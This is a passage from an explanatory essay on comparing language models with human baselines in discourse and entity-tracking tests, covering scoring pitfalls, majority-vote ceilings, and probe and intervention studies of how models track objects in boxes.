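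The Pythia models scored at or below chance on the open questions because they had no training in answering questions. In another family, OLMo 2, which has both base and instruction-trained versions, instruction training raised scores on the open questions by up to 52.4 points. It didn't improve scores on the probability measure, where the smallest model fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Drożdż and Heilbron conclude that instruction training helps a model express what it has tracked but doesn't improve the tracking.

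Whether a model "exceeds human performance", in the words of their paper's title, can therefore depend on the format. The smallest OLMo 2 base model outscored people when the researchers compared probabilities. Its instruction-trained version scored 55.3% on the open questions, compared with 75.3% for people, although the models were also tested on a fifth level of stories that people were not. Only the biggest models beat people in both formats.

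### How far can we trust the comparison?

When calculating the human scores, Drożdż and Heilbron excluded anyone who scored below 50% on a task, which removed seven of the 48 people from the open questions and five from the choices. If they had kept everyone, the averages would have been below 72% and 77%, instead of 75.3% and 79.3%.

The excluded participants may not have been paying attention, in which case their scores are weak evidence about human ability. But someone who tried hard and did badly would have been excluded too. The rule also wouldn't exclude everyone who guessed, since a person who guessed on all 18 choices would have about a 59% chance of getting at least nine right and staying in the sample. The researchers made a similar allowance for the Pythia models by not analysing their answers to the open questions any further.

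A model could also choose correctly just by favouring places the story has already named. In several of the example stories that Drożdż and Heilbron provide, the wrong continuation takes the object from a place the story never mentioned. After Dora puts a photo into the bag, the right continuation has her pick it up from the bag and the wrong one has her pick it up from the drawer. The researchers checked for a different shortcut by replacing the objects with made-up words such as "pothlard" and with things nobody keeps in a basket, such as a volcano. Accuracy stayed within 3 points, so the models weren't relying on what people usually keep in baskets and drawers. But that check changed only the objects, so it doesn't rule out a preference for places already named.

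The shortcut makes the result for the 410-million-parameter model less convincing. It matters less for Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, which also did well on open questions about complex stories, where they had to pick one of several places the story mentioned.

Even there, the task demands less than the boxes task. In the example stories, the answer is always in the last sentence that moves the object, so a reader can ignore every earlier event. In the boxes task, a reader may have to combine the opening description with several operations to say what is in a box. This may be why such small models did well on the stories, when earlier work had found tracking only in much larger models or models trained on a lot of code. Drożdż and Heilbron think that size or code training may have been needed earlier because the boxes task is procedural. They can't tell whether code is necessary, because the training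 data for Pythia and OLMo 2 included some.

They don't claim that these models understand long texts as well as people do, and they cite evidence that much larger models are worse than people at finding plot holes.

### When people and theory disagree

In Emma's story, the watch is in the basket, so "drawer" is wrong even if most readers say it. The dog-and-cat test depends more on people's judgments, since "The cat follows him wherever he goes" is odd because of how English speakers use and understand such sentences. When people disagree with the answer key on a test like that, the key may be wrong.

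Zhu and colleagues found several disagreements of this kind. They began with a case where people and theory agree. "He dreamed of the harvest" can follow "A farmer worked in the field" but not "Every farmer worked in the field", because "every farmer" doesn't introduce one particular farmer. Within a single sentence, "he" is fine with both, as in "Every farmer worked in the field before he dreamed of the harvest". So putting "he" in a separate sentence should cost more with "every" than with "a". Writing P₁ for the probability of the one-sentence version and P₂ for the two-sentence version, a model is right if:

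P₁(every) − P₂(every) > P₁(a) − P₂(a)

People were at ceiling on this contrast. The Llama 3 models were right about 75% of the time, and two OpenAI models did worse.

The models did better than people with "if" and "whenever". A classic example in semantics is "If John owns a donkey, he beats it". In theory, the next sentence can't be "It is a big one", since John may not own a donkey. The same sentence is fine after "John owns a donkey, and he beats it". The models were at ceiling on this contrast, while people were above chance but clearly lower. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since a model's result combined four probabilities while each person chose the more acceptable of two texts.

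The researchers then changed the continuation to "He also feeds it". According to the theory, this should be just as bad after "if" or "whenever", because "it" still has no donkey to refer to. The models still preferred the version with "and", but people preferred the versions with "if" and "whenever". Zhu and colleagues suggest that people take the second sentence as part of the same supposition, so that it means John also feeds any donkey he owns. The linguist Craige Roberts described readings of this kind in 1989.

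In another comparison, the theory allows "There was no manuscript, or it was hidden by the librarian" but rules out "Either there was a manuscript, or it was hidden by the librarian". People had no clear preference between the two, but the models preferred the one the theory rules out.

Zhu and colleagues count the models' results with "He also feeds it" as a success because the models' answers matched the theory. But a theory of what a pronoun can refer to is meant to describe what speakers accept. If speakers consistently accept a sentence that the theory forbids, and the sentence has a sensible reading that makes it acceptable, the theory needs an exception. A model that rejects the sentence then differs from competent speakers, even though its answer matches the answer key.

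When people's judgments conflict with a theory, the theory is sometimes right. Readers who get lost in Chomsky's sentence about the man, the boy and the students can see that it is grammatical once someone explains it, so their first reaction was a mistake by their own standards. We can often tell whether the people or the theory is wrong by giving people more time or an explanation. If they change their minds, the theory was probably right. Explaining the donkey sentence would more likely confirm their choice, because they would see the reading on which "He also feeds it" makes sense.

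When people's answers on items with "wants to" and "doubt" differed from what the theory predicted, Schuster and Linzen (2022) warned that the models' results on those items should also be read with caution, and they replaced the items. Such an item can't count for or against a model until the disagreement is resolved.

### How averaging makes a ceiling

A group of people can be at ceiling even if nobody in it is. Suppose that ten people answer each item, that each of them is right 80% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The number of ways to choose k of the ten people is C(10, k), so the chance that at least six of them are right is:

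Σ C(10, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.97, summing from k = 6 to k = 10

A group of people who each get a fifth of their answers wrong scores 97% if we count an item as correct when most of the group gets it right.

| Accuracy of each person | Items on which at least six of ten are right |
|---|---|
| 40% | 17% |
| 60% | 63% |
| 70% | 85% |
| 80% | 97% |
| 90% | 99.8% |

The top row shows that pooling can also have the opposite effect. Pooling people's answers removes scattered mistakes, but when most people misread the same item, it exaggerates the error by hiding the minority who read it correctly.

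The studies of discourse tasks combined their participants' answers in different ways. In Schuster and Linzen's first experiment, ten people judged each context. An item fitted the expected pattern if, for example, more people chose the remark about the cake after "Michael baked a cake" than after "Michael didn't bake a cake". If each person made the expected choice 80% of the time, the group would score above 99% by this rule. If each person did so 60% of the time, the group would score about 76%.

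Schuster and Linzen don't say how they combined people's answers in their second experiment, which includes the dog-and-cat sentence. They report that people made the expected choice on almost all items, which could mean that the researchers scored each item by the group's preference. We can't tell from this result how often a single participant was wrong.

The human result also doesn't show whether individual people are systematic. Each participant judged only a few items, and none saw more than one arrangement of the same item, to stop similar sentences from interfering with each other. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether any one person would get all four arrangements of an item right, the strict standard that GPT-3 failed on nearly half of the items. A person who was right 95% of the time and made errors at random would meet that standard on about 81% of items. Most people would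 probably do much better on it than GPT-3.

Zhu and Frank compared average ratings, so one person's careless rating had little effect. Zhu and colleagues had at least five people judge each item and excluded the 19 of 104 participants who got too many easy filler items wrong. They don't say how they combined the remaining judgments. Drożdż and Heilbron scored every answer separately, so individual mistakes lowered the human score.

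Scoring people by majority vote can make them look much more accurate. If all of Drożdż and Heilbron's participants had the same 79.3% chance of being right on every choice, the majority answer in groups of ten would have been right about 96% of the time. Researchers could then use the same answers to describe people as near ceiling or as wrong on a fifth of the items.

A model is usually scored individually. In a continuation comparison, it gives one answer to each item, so every mistake lowers its score. For a fair comparison, researchers can score people individually, as Drożdż and Heilbron did, or pool the model's answers too. For example, they can reword each item several times and take the model's most common answer. Pooling would help a model whose mistakes depend on the wording, but not one that makes the same mistake however the item is worded.

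### Recent guidance on human baselines

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), addresses this problem. It recommends giving people and AI systems the same tasks, instructions, examples, answer format and tools. The human sample would be representative of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Researchers would then report the percentage of this sample that the system outperforms, so that they compare it with individuals rather than a pooled group.

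The share of people a model outperforms is a useful measure when people's scores are spread out, as they were on the stories about tidying a room. It can mislead when most people are at ceiling. Suppose 90% of people get every item on an easy test right, and a model gets 98% of the items right. The model outperforms at most 10% of people, which sounds like a serious weakness, although it is only 2 points below a perfect score. On a test like the dog-and-cat test, it is better to report the size of the gap as well.

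*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, asks evaluators to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what resources they had and how their test differed from the model's. Evaluators who summarize the human results with something other than the average, or the measure they used for the model, should explain why. Under this standard, evaluators who reported only that people were right on almost all items would also have to explain how they got from individual answers to that result.

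Some new benchmarks set a higher bar than typical human performance. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems plan research experiments, has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt as its baseline. This makes sense for testing whether AI can match good expert work, but it overstates how well one expert usually does. If two people each had an independent 80% chance of success on a task, at least one of them would succeed 96% of the time.

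Other papers take their human scores from earlier studies. *CogArena* (2026), for example, gives AI agents versions of psychology experiments and takes most of its human results from the original studies. It warns that a difference between agents and people could come from how its version of a task differs from the original. Its images for one visual task are probably easier to recognize than the original photographs, so people would likely score higher on the new version than the published human score. An agent could then match the published score but do worse than people would on the same images. The planned remedy is to test people on the new versions.

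### What a ceiling shows

When a group of people scores at ceiling on a test, we learn that its items are clear and that people share a standard for answering them. If the items were ambiguous or the answer key were often wrong, people would disagree with each other or with the key. This clarity and agreement are hard to achieve in a test of language, as the trouble with "wants to" and "doubt" shows. They also make a model's low score more informative, because we can't blame the key for many of the model's mistakes.

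But this rules out only one explanation for a score such as 84%. People's scores are evidence about the items and about people, so they can't show whether the model guesses, slips or follows a shortcut.

A human ceiling shows that the test demands little of people beyond the competence itself, but the test may still be hard for another system that has the competence. A ceiling also doesn't show that having the competence means never making a mistake. If the group's result was pooled, its members may have made many. Even if people really were right every time, that would only show how reliable the ability is in people. If a model scores lower, we can conclude that it is less reliable than people on these items under these conditions. To conclude that it lacks the ability, we need evidence about why it fails.

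### Do people below ceiling lack the competence?

Researchers rarely conclude from people's errors that people lack the competence. When Zhu and Frank compared contexts with one dog and two, people got 75% of the items right, or 12 out of 16. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. Zhu and Frank still credit people with "systematic awareness" of the rules involved. Drożdż and Heilbron attribute their participants' errors to the effort of following a complex situation. On the simplest open questions, where someone had put one object in one place, people were wrong about 13% of the time. Nobody would infer that some of them don't understand "She put it into the basket". They were probably distracted, in a hurry or typing carelessly.

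There can be good reasons to draw different conclusions about people and models that get the same score. Without such a reason, it would be a double standard to excuse these mistakes in people but treat the same score from a model as proof that it lacks the competence.

A low score on one test should change our opinion of a person less than our opinion of a new model, because we know more about people. An adult who speaks English has already followed thousands of conversations about objects being moved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain low score is four times as likely from someone who lacks the ability as from someone who has it. If we were 99% sure beforehand that a person had the ability, we should still be about 96% sure after seeing the score. If we were 50% sure about a new model, the same score should lower our confidence to 20%.

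This reason applies only while we know little about the model. If it has followed long documents correctly in thousands of other cases, we should start with more confidence in it too. Success on other tasks is weaker evidence if the model could have used a shortcut, and we should worry more about shortcuts in a system that has read far more text than any person has.

We also often know why people fail and can check the explanation. People usually do better when time limits and memory demands are removed. For example, the participants tested by Rakshit and colleagues did better when they could reread the text. We can excuse a model's errors in the same way if removing a specific obstacle improves its answers without giving them away. The fact that people make mistakes too isn't enough to excuse them.

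Finally, people and models may make different mistakes. Someone who wrongly says that Emma's pen is in the box, where it was before she moved it, probably remembered the pen but missed the move. If they say "basket", they may have confused the pen with the watch or the photo. A model that named a place the story never mentioned would be making a stranger mistake. Two readers with the same score could make such different errors that we would see one's as slips and doubt that the other was following the story at all. Drożdż and Heilbron couldn't make this comparison, because the answer choices allowed only one kind of error and the answers to the open questions were hard to sort into comparable groups.

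## Does it matter how a model reaches its answers?

In one of Drożdż and Heilbron's stories, a reader can find Emma's watch by following every move, or by looking back for the last sentence that mentions it. Both methods give the right answer, so the score can't show which one the reader used. Researchers can sometimes find out which method a language model used, because they can record and change what happens inside the network.

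### Probes and interventions

A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers. In each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token.

A probe, like the one Wang and colleagues trained to detect grammaticality, looks for a pattern in a model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is above a threshold. To find out whether a model's activations show that a text has introduced a dog, a researcher collects activations from many texts, labels each text by whether it introduces a dog, and has a computer find the weights that best separate the two groups. If the probe then works on new texts, the activations contain information about whether a text introduces a dog.

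A model may not use the information that a probe can read from its activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so a successful probe doesn't show what the model's answers depend on. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed this by training models on data in which some property of the sentences never varied. The property couldn't help with the task, but probes could still learn to read it from the activations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, such information may be left over from earlier processing.

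A probe can also memorize answers instead of reading them from the model. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave words random labels and trained a probe to predict them. Nothing in the model corresponds to these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 90% on real labels and 85% on random ones has a selectivity of 5 points, so its 90% is weak evidence about the model.

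An *intervention* changes the activations and lets the model continue from there. For example, a researcher could run a model on "John doesn't own a dog", copy its activations at the word "dog", and paste them in at the same word while the model processes "John owns a dog". If "The dog follows him wherever he goes" becomes less probable, the model was using something in the replaced activations. A probe can't show this, because it doesn't change the model's answer.

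Other interventions erase information from a model's activations. Millière describes a 2021 study that removed information such as parts of speech and measured how much worse the model became at its main task. Removing some information that a probe could read accurately had little effect. But information is hard to erase cleanly. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) notes that BERT could often recover information in later layers after researchers had erased it in early ones. Erasure may therefore have no effect because it missed a second copy of the information, or a large effect because it damaged something else.

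### What the beaker experiments showed

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) used both methods in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, the study of coloured liquids in seven beakers that Kim and Schuster later criticized. The models, T5 and BART, process the whole input text before they generate any output. Their activations at the opening words "the second beaker has 2 red" can therefore reflect a later instruction to drain that beaker. The researchers tested whether a probe could predict each beaker's final contents from the activations at its opening description.

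Kim and Schuster found that nearly all the beakers the probe got right were unchanged or empty. Even with T5, which did better than BART, the probe got all seven beakers right only 14.3% of the time.

Li and colleagues also used texts from a game in which a player explores rooms, opens doors and picks things up. The probe reached 96.9% on these texts. But the games used to train the probe were very similar to those used to test it. Some facts, such as which room a piece of furniture was in, were the same in every game, so the probe could learn them without any information from the model. Kim and Schuster calculated that always giving the most common answer from the training games would have been right 88.5% of the time.

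The intervention gave better evidence. Li and colleagues took two texts that opened with the same description but ended with instructions to drain different beakers. They ran the model on the first text, but replaced its activations for the beaker drained in the second text with the activations from that text. If the activations represent what is in the beakers, the model should then continue as if both drained beakers were empty and not, for example, write an instruction to pour from either. T5's next instruction was consistent with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% without the replacement.

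So the model did use something in its activations for the beaker's opening description. Kim and Schuster replied that those activations might only encode the word "drain", since the replacement activations always came from a beaker that an instruction had just emptied. A better test would use a beaker that had gone from two units of red to four through several instructions, because no single word would then indicate its contents.

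### How models answer questions about boxes

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Zilu Tang, Qiao Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside models when they do Kim and Schuster's boxes task. It focuses mainly on Code Llama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B.

When asked about one box, the 13B model had information about that box but apparently no running list of what was in all the others. To find out whether the models kept such a list, the researchers trained probes on the activations at the end of an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". One set of probes, trained to predict where every object was, located fewer than 30% of the objects mentioned in the text, when guessing would have located about 12%. Another set, trained to predict only whether each object was in Box 1, was right almost 90% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

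The model might have worked out the contents of each box earlier, while processing the instructions. To check this, Tang and colleagues trained probes on the activations at the box numbers in the instructions. These probes detected only 29% of the objects in the box at that point, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were really there. At the end of the question, the figures were 63% and 57%.

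Another possibility was that the model applied the instructions one after another while processing the question. The contents of Box 1 after the first instruction should then be readable in an earlier layer than its final contents. But both became readable in about the same layers. The researchers concluded that the models gather the relevant information all at once, when the question shows which box matters, rather than updating the boxes as the text goes on.

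A failed probe doesn't prove that information is absent, since a more complex probe might find it. It is still reasonable to conclude that the information is absent here, because probes of the same simple kind could recover the contents of the box mentioned in the question.

Interventions showed how the 13B model finds an object that someone has put in a box. The researchers ran the model on a text in which the second object on the opening list, an orange, was in Box 1. They then copied activations from the end of that text into a new text, in which the second object was a jade in Box 2. When asked about Box 1 in the new text, the model tended to answer "jade". The copied activations carried the object's position in the text rather than its name, and the model retrieved the object at that position.

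### A mark on the object

Removing an object works differently. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", the model has to leave the jar out when it lists what is in Box 2. Tang and colleagues found that an instruction like this made "jar" a less likely answer compared with the other objects. The effect was smaller, but still present, when the question was about a different box.

The researchers trained probes to read whether the jar was in Box 2, had been removed from it or had never been there. The probes worked well at both the word "jar" and the number "2". The researchers then erased the information the probes had found. When they erased it at the number, the model still left out the removed jar. When they erased it at "jar", in the early layers, the model listed the jar again. So the model was using the information at "jar" to leave the jar out, not the information at the number. The probes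 alone couldn't have shown which of the two the model used.

This matters because the models process text from left to right. When they reach "jar" in "Remove the jar from Box 2", they haven't yet reached the number, so the mark can't depend on which box the instruction names.

The original test could not expose this, because each object occurs in it only once. If there is only one jar, removing it from everywhere gives the same answers as removing it from Box 2. Because Tang and colleagues knew about the mark, they could predict which texts would cause mistakes, and they wrote three new kinds of items, with 300 of each.

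One kind asks the model to remove something from a box that doesn't contain it. Suppose Box 0 contains a pill and Box 3 contains a hat, and the text continues "Remove the hat from Box 0. Box 3 contains". Box 0 has no hat, so the hat should stay in Box 3. But the model puts a removal mark on "hat" before it reaches "Box 0". The mark then makes "hat" a less likely answer for Box 3, just as it would if someone had taken the hat out of Box 3. The 13B model wrongly left out the hat 84% of the time.

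In the second kind, Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill, and removing the one in Box 0 makes the model leave out the one in Box 3. In the third, someone removes a peach from Box 1 and then puts it into Box 0, but the model leaves it out of Box 0's contents. The researchers then took the items each model had got wrong in this way and tested whether erasing the mark would make the model include the missing object.

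| What the text does | 13B model fails | Failures repaired | 70B model fails | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes an object from a box it isn't in | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Removes one of two objects with the same name | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Removes an object, then puts it in another box | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The repairs matter because the failure rates alone don't prove that the mark was responsible. The 13B model often leaves things out anyway. In a separate test with one added object, it tended to name either the original contents of the box or the addition, but rarely both. If erasing the mark brings the object back, the mark probably kept it out. The repair figures are somewhat inflated, because they come from the layer where erasing worked best. The 50% in the bottom row is based on only about three failures (1% of 300 items), so it means almost nothing.

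Erasing the mark worked least well for the 13B model when an object had been removed and put somewhere else. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model also has to get the order of the two instructions right, and that erasing a mark can't provide that order.

The items with two pills are probably the fairest test, because there is nothing odd about removing one of two pills. But someone who reads "Remove the hat from Box 0" when the only hat is in Box 3 might reasonably think the writer meant Box 3. The researchers didn't test any people, so we don't know how often people would answer as the models did.

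The models also got no instructions or worked examples in the main experiments. With two examples, the 70B model's accuracy on boxes whose contents had changed once rose from 28.8% to 91.3%. Examples might therefore lower the failure rates in the table too. They probably wouldn't eliminate the problem, because in most of the models tested with examples, removing an object from one box still made it a less likely answer for another.

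### A narrower competence or a different one?

On one interpretation of these results, the models have a narrower competence than their scores suggested. They can handle removal as long as no two objects share a name and no removed object comes back. The original items all met these conditions, so the scores couldn't reveal this limit.

Davies and colleagues propose a definition of competence that supports this interpretation. They first list the properties that should determine the right answer to a task, and others that shouldn't affect it. They then change the model's internal representation of each property and check whether its answer changes when it should. If M is the model's answer to a text x after an intervention z, G is the answer that a correct account of the task would give, and S measures how similar the two answers are, then:

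competence = average of S(M(x, z), G(x, z)) over many texts and interventions

This definition was tested on BERT and RoBERTa with 14 tasks about how words are related, such as filling the gap in "A laser is a ___ which creates coherent light". On the boxes task, the box named in an instruction is one of the properties that should matter. The removal mark doesn't depend on which box is named, so by this definition the 13B model would be less competent at removal than its answers to the original items suggest.

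The other interpretation is that the models have a real ability that works differently from ours. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model's method can't be general if it differs substantially from the human one. They would say that a network can add if it learns a method that works for any two numbers, even if people don't use that method. They accept that we have to start by comparing models with people, because human abilities are the ones we know best. But if we made the human method part of the definition of an ability, no experiment could show that a model had it.

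Requiring models to follow a text the way people do would also be hard, because nobody knows exactly how people do it. Schuster and Linzen write that, according to many theories, people keep a mental file on each entity, but that no theory fully specifies how they do this.

Millière and Rathkopf judge a method by whether it is general and flexible. This standard is a good way to decide between the two interpretations, and it gives different results for the two parts of the models' method.

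Gathering information when the question comes isn't obviously worse than keeping a running list. Someone with the text in front of them might also wait for the question. If you ask what is in Box 3, they can look for the sentences that mention Box 3 and ignore the rest.

This gets harder when an instruction doesn't name the objects. After "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 3", a reader has to work out what was in Box 2. Kim and Schuster tested GPT-3.5 on instructions like this and found that it did better than random guessing, but its advantage shrank quickly as more instructions affected the box. GPT-4 did considerably better but also got worse with more instructions. Kim and Schuster also trained T5 on the task, and almost all its remaining mistakes were on items that required interpreting such instructions. Tang and colleagues didn't look inside models on this kind of item, so we don't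 know whether gathering caused the mistakes.

A long chain of such instructions should be a problem for any model that has to answer immediately, because it has a fixed number of layers to work through it. But a model that writes out its reasoning can list what is in each box after every instruction, even if it keeps no such list in its activations.

The removal mark fails the test of generality. It leads to wrong answers about short, simple texts because it doesn't depend on which box the instruction names. Our objection holds however people do the task. A shop assistant who sold the last umbrella in one branch and crossed umbrellas off every branch's stock list would also be using a bad method.

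Erasing the mark corrected most of the failures on two of the three kinds of item, but this doesn't show that the models have a general ability that the mark only interferes with. On those items, the right answer about Box 3 is the one the model would give if it ignored the instruction to remove something. Erasing the mark makes it do roughly that, so the intervention comes close to supplying the answer. On the original items, the same intervention made the models list objects that had been removed. To show a hidden general ability, an intervention would have to make the model both leave the pill out of Box 0 and keep it in Box 3.

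The 70B model is harder to classify. It almost always got the peach right after someone had put it in another box, but lost the second pill in about a quarter of cases. Tang and colleagues suspect that models also have a way of removing objects from a particular box, but one too weak to override the mark. The larger model may depend less on the mark. If so, its competence is broader than the smaller model's but still incomplete.

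These failures resemble one that Zhu and Frank found. Given "John owns a dog and Mark owns a dog too", the models they tested seemed not to treat the second "a dog" as a new dog. In both cases, the same noun describes two things. The models and tasks were different, so the resemblance may be a coincidence, but an intervention could test whether the failures have a common cause.

### Circuits for discourse relations

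Researchers have also looked for the parts of a model that deal with how one sentence relates to the next. A *circuit* is a small set of connections in a network that accounts for most of the network's behaviour on a task. In *Discursive Circuits*, Miao and Kan (2025) searched for circuits in a medium-sized GPT-2. They gave the model a beginning such as "Bob is hungry" and two possible endings. The right ending is "he goes to the canteen" after "so" and "the canteen is closed" after "but".

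Researchers looked for the circuit behind the model's choice by estimating how much each connection would shift that choice if its activity after "but" were replaced with its activity after "so". About 0.2% of the connections were enough to restore roughly 90% of the full model's preference for the ending that fits "so". Random sets of the same size had almost no effect. Connections that other researchers had identified for a different task, working out who receives something in a sentence, restored about half of the preference.

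Miao and Kan found circuits using one scheme for classifying discourse relations, and these circuits also worked on texts from two other schemes. They think the model may have a shared representation of these relations, which would be a sign of a general method. But all the items depend on an explicit word such as "so", "but" or "because", and the researchers used the same set of these words for all three schemes. A circuit that responded to "but" by favouring a disappointing ending could transfer just as well.

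The model had also been trained on similar items beforehand, so the circuits may partly be a product of that training. The 90% measures how closely the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, not how often the model is right. Even after training, the model chose the right ending only about 80% of the time. A circuit can therefore describe accurately how a model works even when the model's way of doing the task is flawed.

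### Do people's shortcuts meet the standard?

People don't always read by a fully general method either. Psychologists call it *good-enough comprehension* when readers get the gist without working out every detail. A well-known example is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. Moses fits the biblical theme well enough that they don't check the name.

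A similar shortcut affects how people connect sentences. Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, used Dutch stories from earlier experiments on human readers. In one story, Megan ate a yellow pear but not a green apple. The next morning, she "again" ate an apple. This makes no sense, because she hadn't eaten an apple before. But readers read such sentences faster when the story had mentioned an apple than when it had mentioned only pears. In one of the experiments, they also rated the sentences as more acceptable. Researchers call this a *coherence illusion*.

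Takmaz and colleagues gave the stories to ten language models and measured the surprisal of "apple" after "again". On average, surprisal was higher in the stories that made no sense. But among those stories, it was lower in the ones that included an earlier mention of an apple that Megan did *not* eat. For the two models they compared with eye-tracking data, higher surprisal also went with longer reading times.

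Mentioning an apple shifted people and models in the same direction, but "apple" was still less surprising to the models in the coherent stories, where Megan really had eaten one. The effect of a mention may also help explain the dog-and-cat errors. "He doesn't own a cat" mentions a cat, which may make "the cat" more likely in the next sentence even if the model has processed the negation correctly.

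A shared error doesn't prove a shared mechanism. People are usually thought to make the error because "again" makes them search their memory for an earlier event, and the uneaten apple is similar enough to what they are looking for to interfere. Models tend to give a higher probability to any word that has already appeared, whether or not it is relevant. Takmaz and colleagues think the two effects may have something in common, because a model's attention also retrieves earlier material according to how well it matches. They found that some attention heads, the parts of a network that bring information from one word to another, behaved differently in coherent and incoherent stories. Disabling heads identified in one experiment also had effects in the others. This suggests that the models use some of the same parts for different kinds of story, but it doesn't show that people's memory works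 the same way.

Using a shortcut that can fail doesn't rule out having a competence, since competent people use such shortcuts too. Most readers who fall for the question about Moses see the mistake when someone asks them to check the name, so they also have a more careful method. The evidence against the 13B model is that, in Tang and colleagues' experiments, it showed no sign of a more careful method that it could use when the shortcut failed.

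But the models in those experiments had to answer at once, like someone who answers the Moses question without thinking. The fair comparison would be to let a model list the contents of every box after each instruction, and then see whether it still puts the second pill in Box 3.
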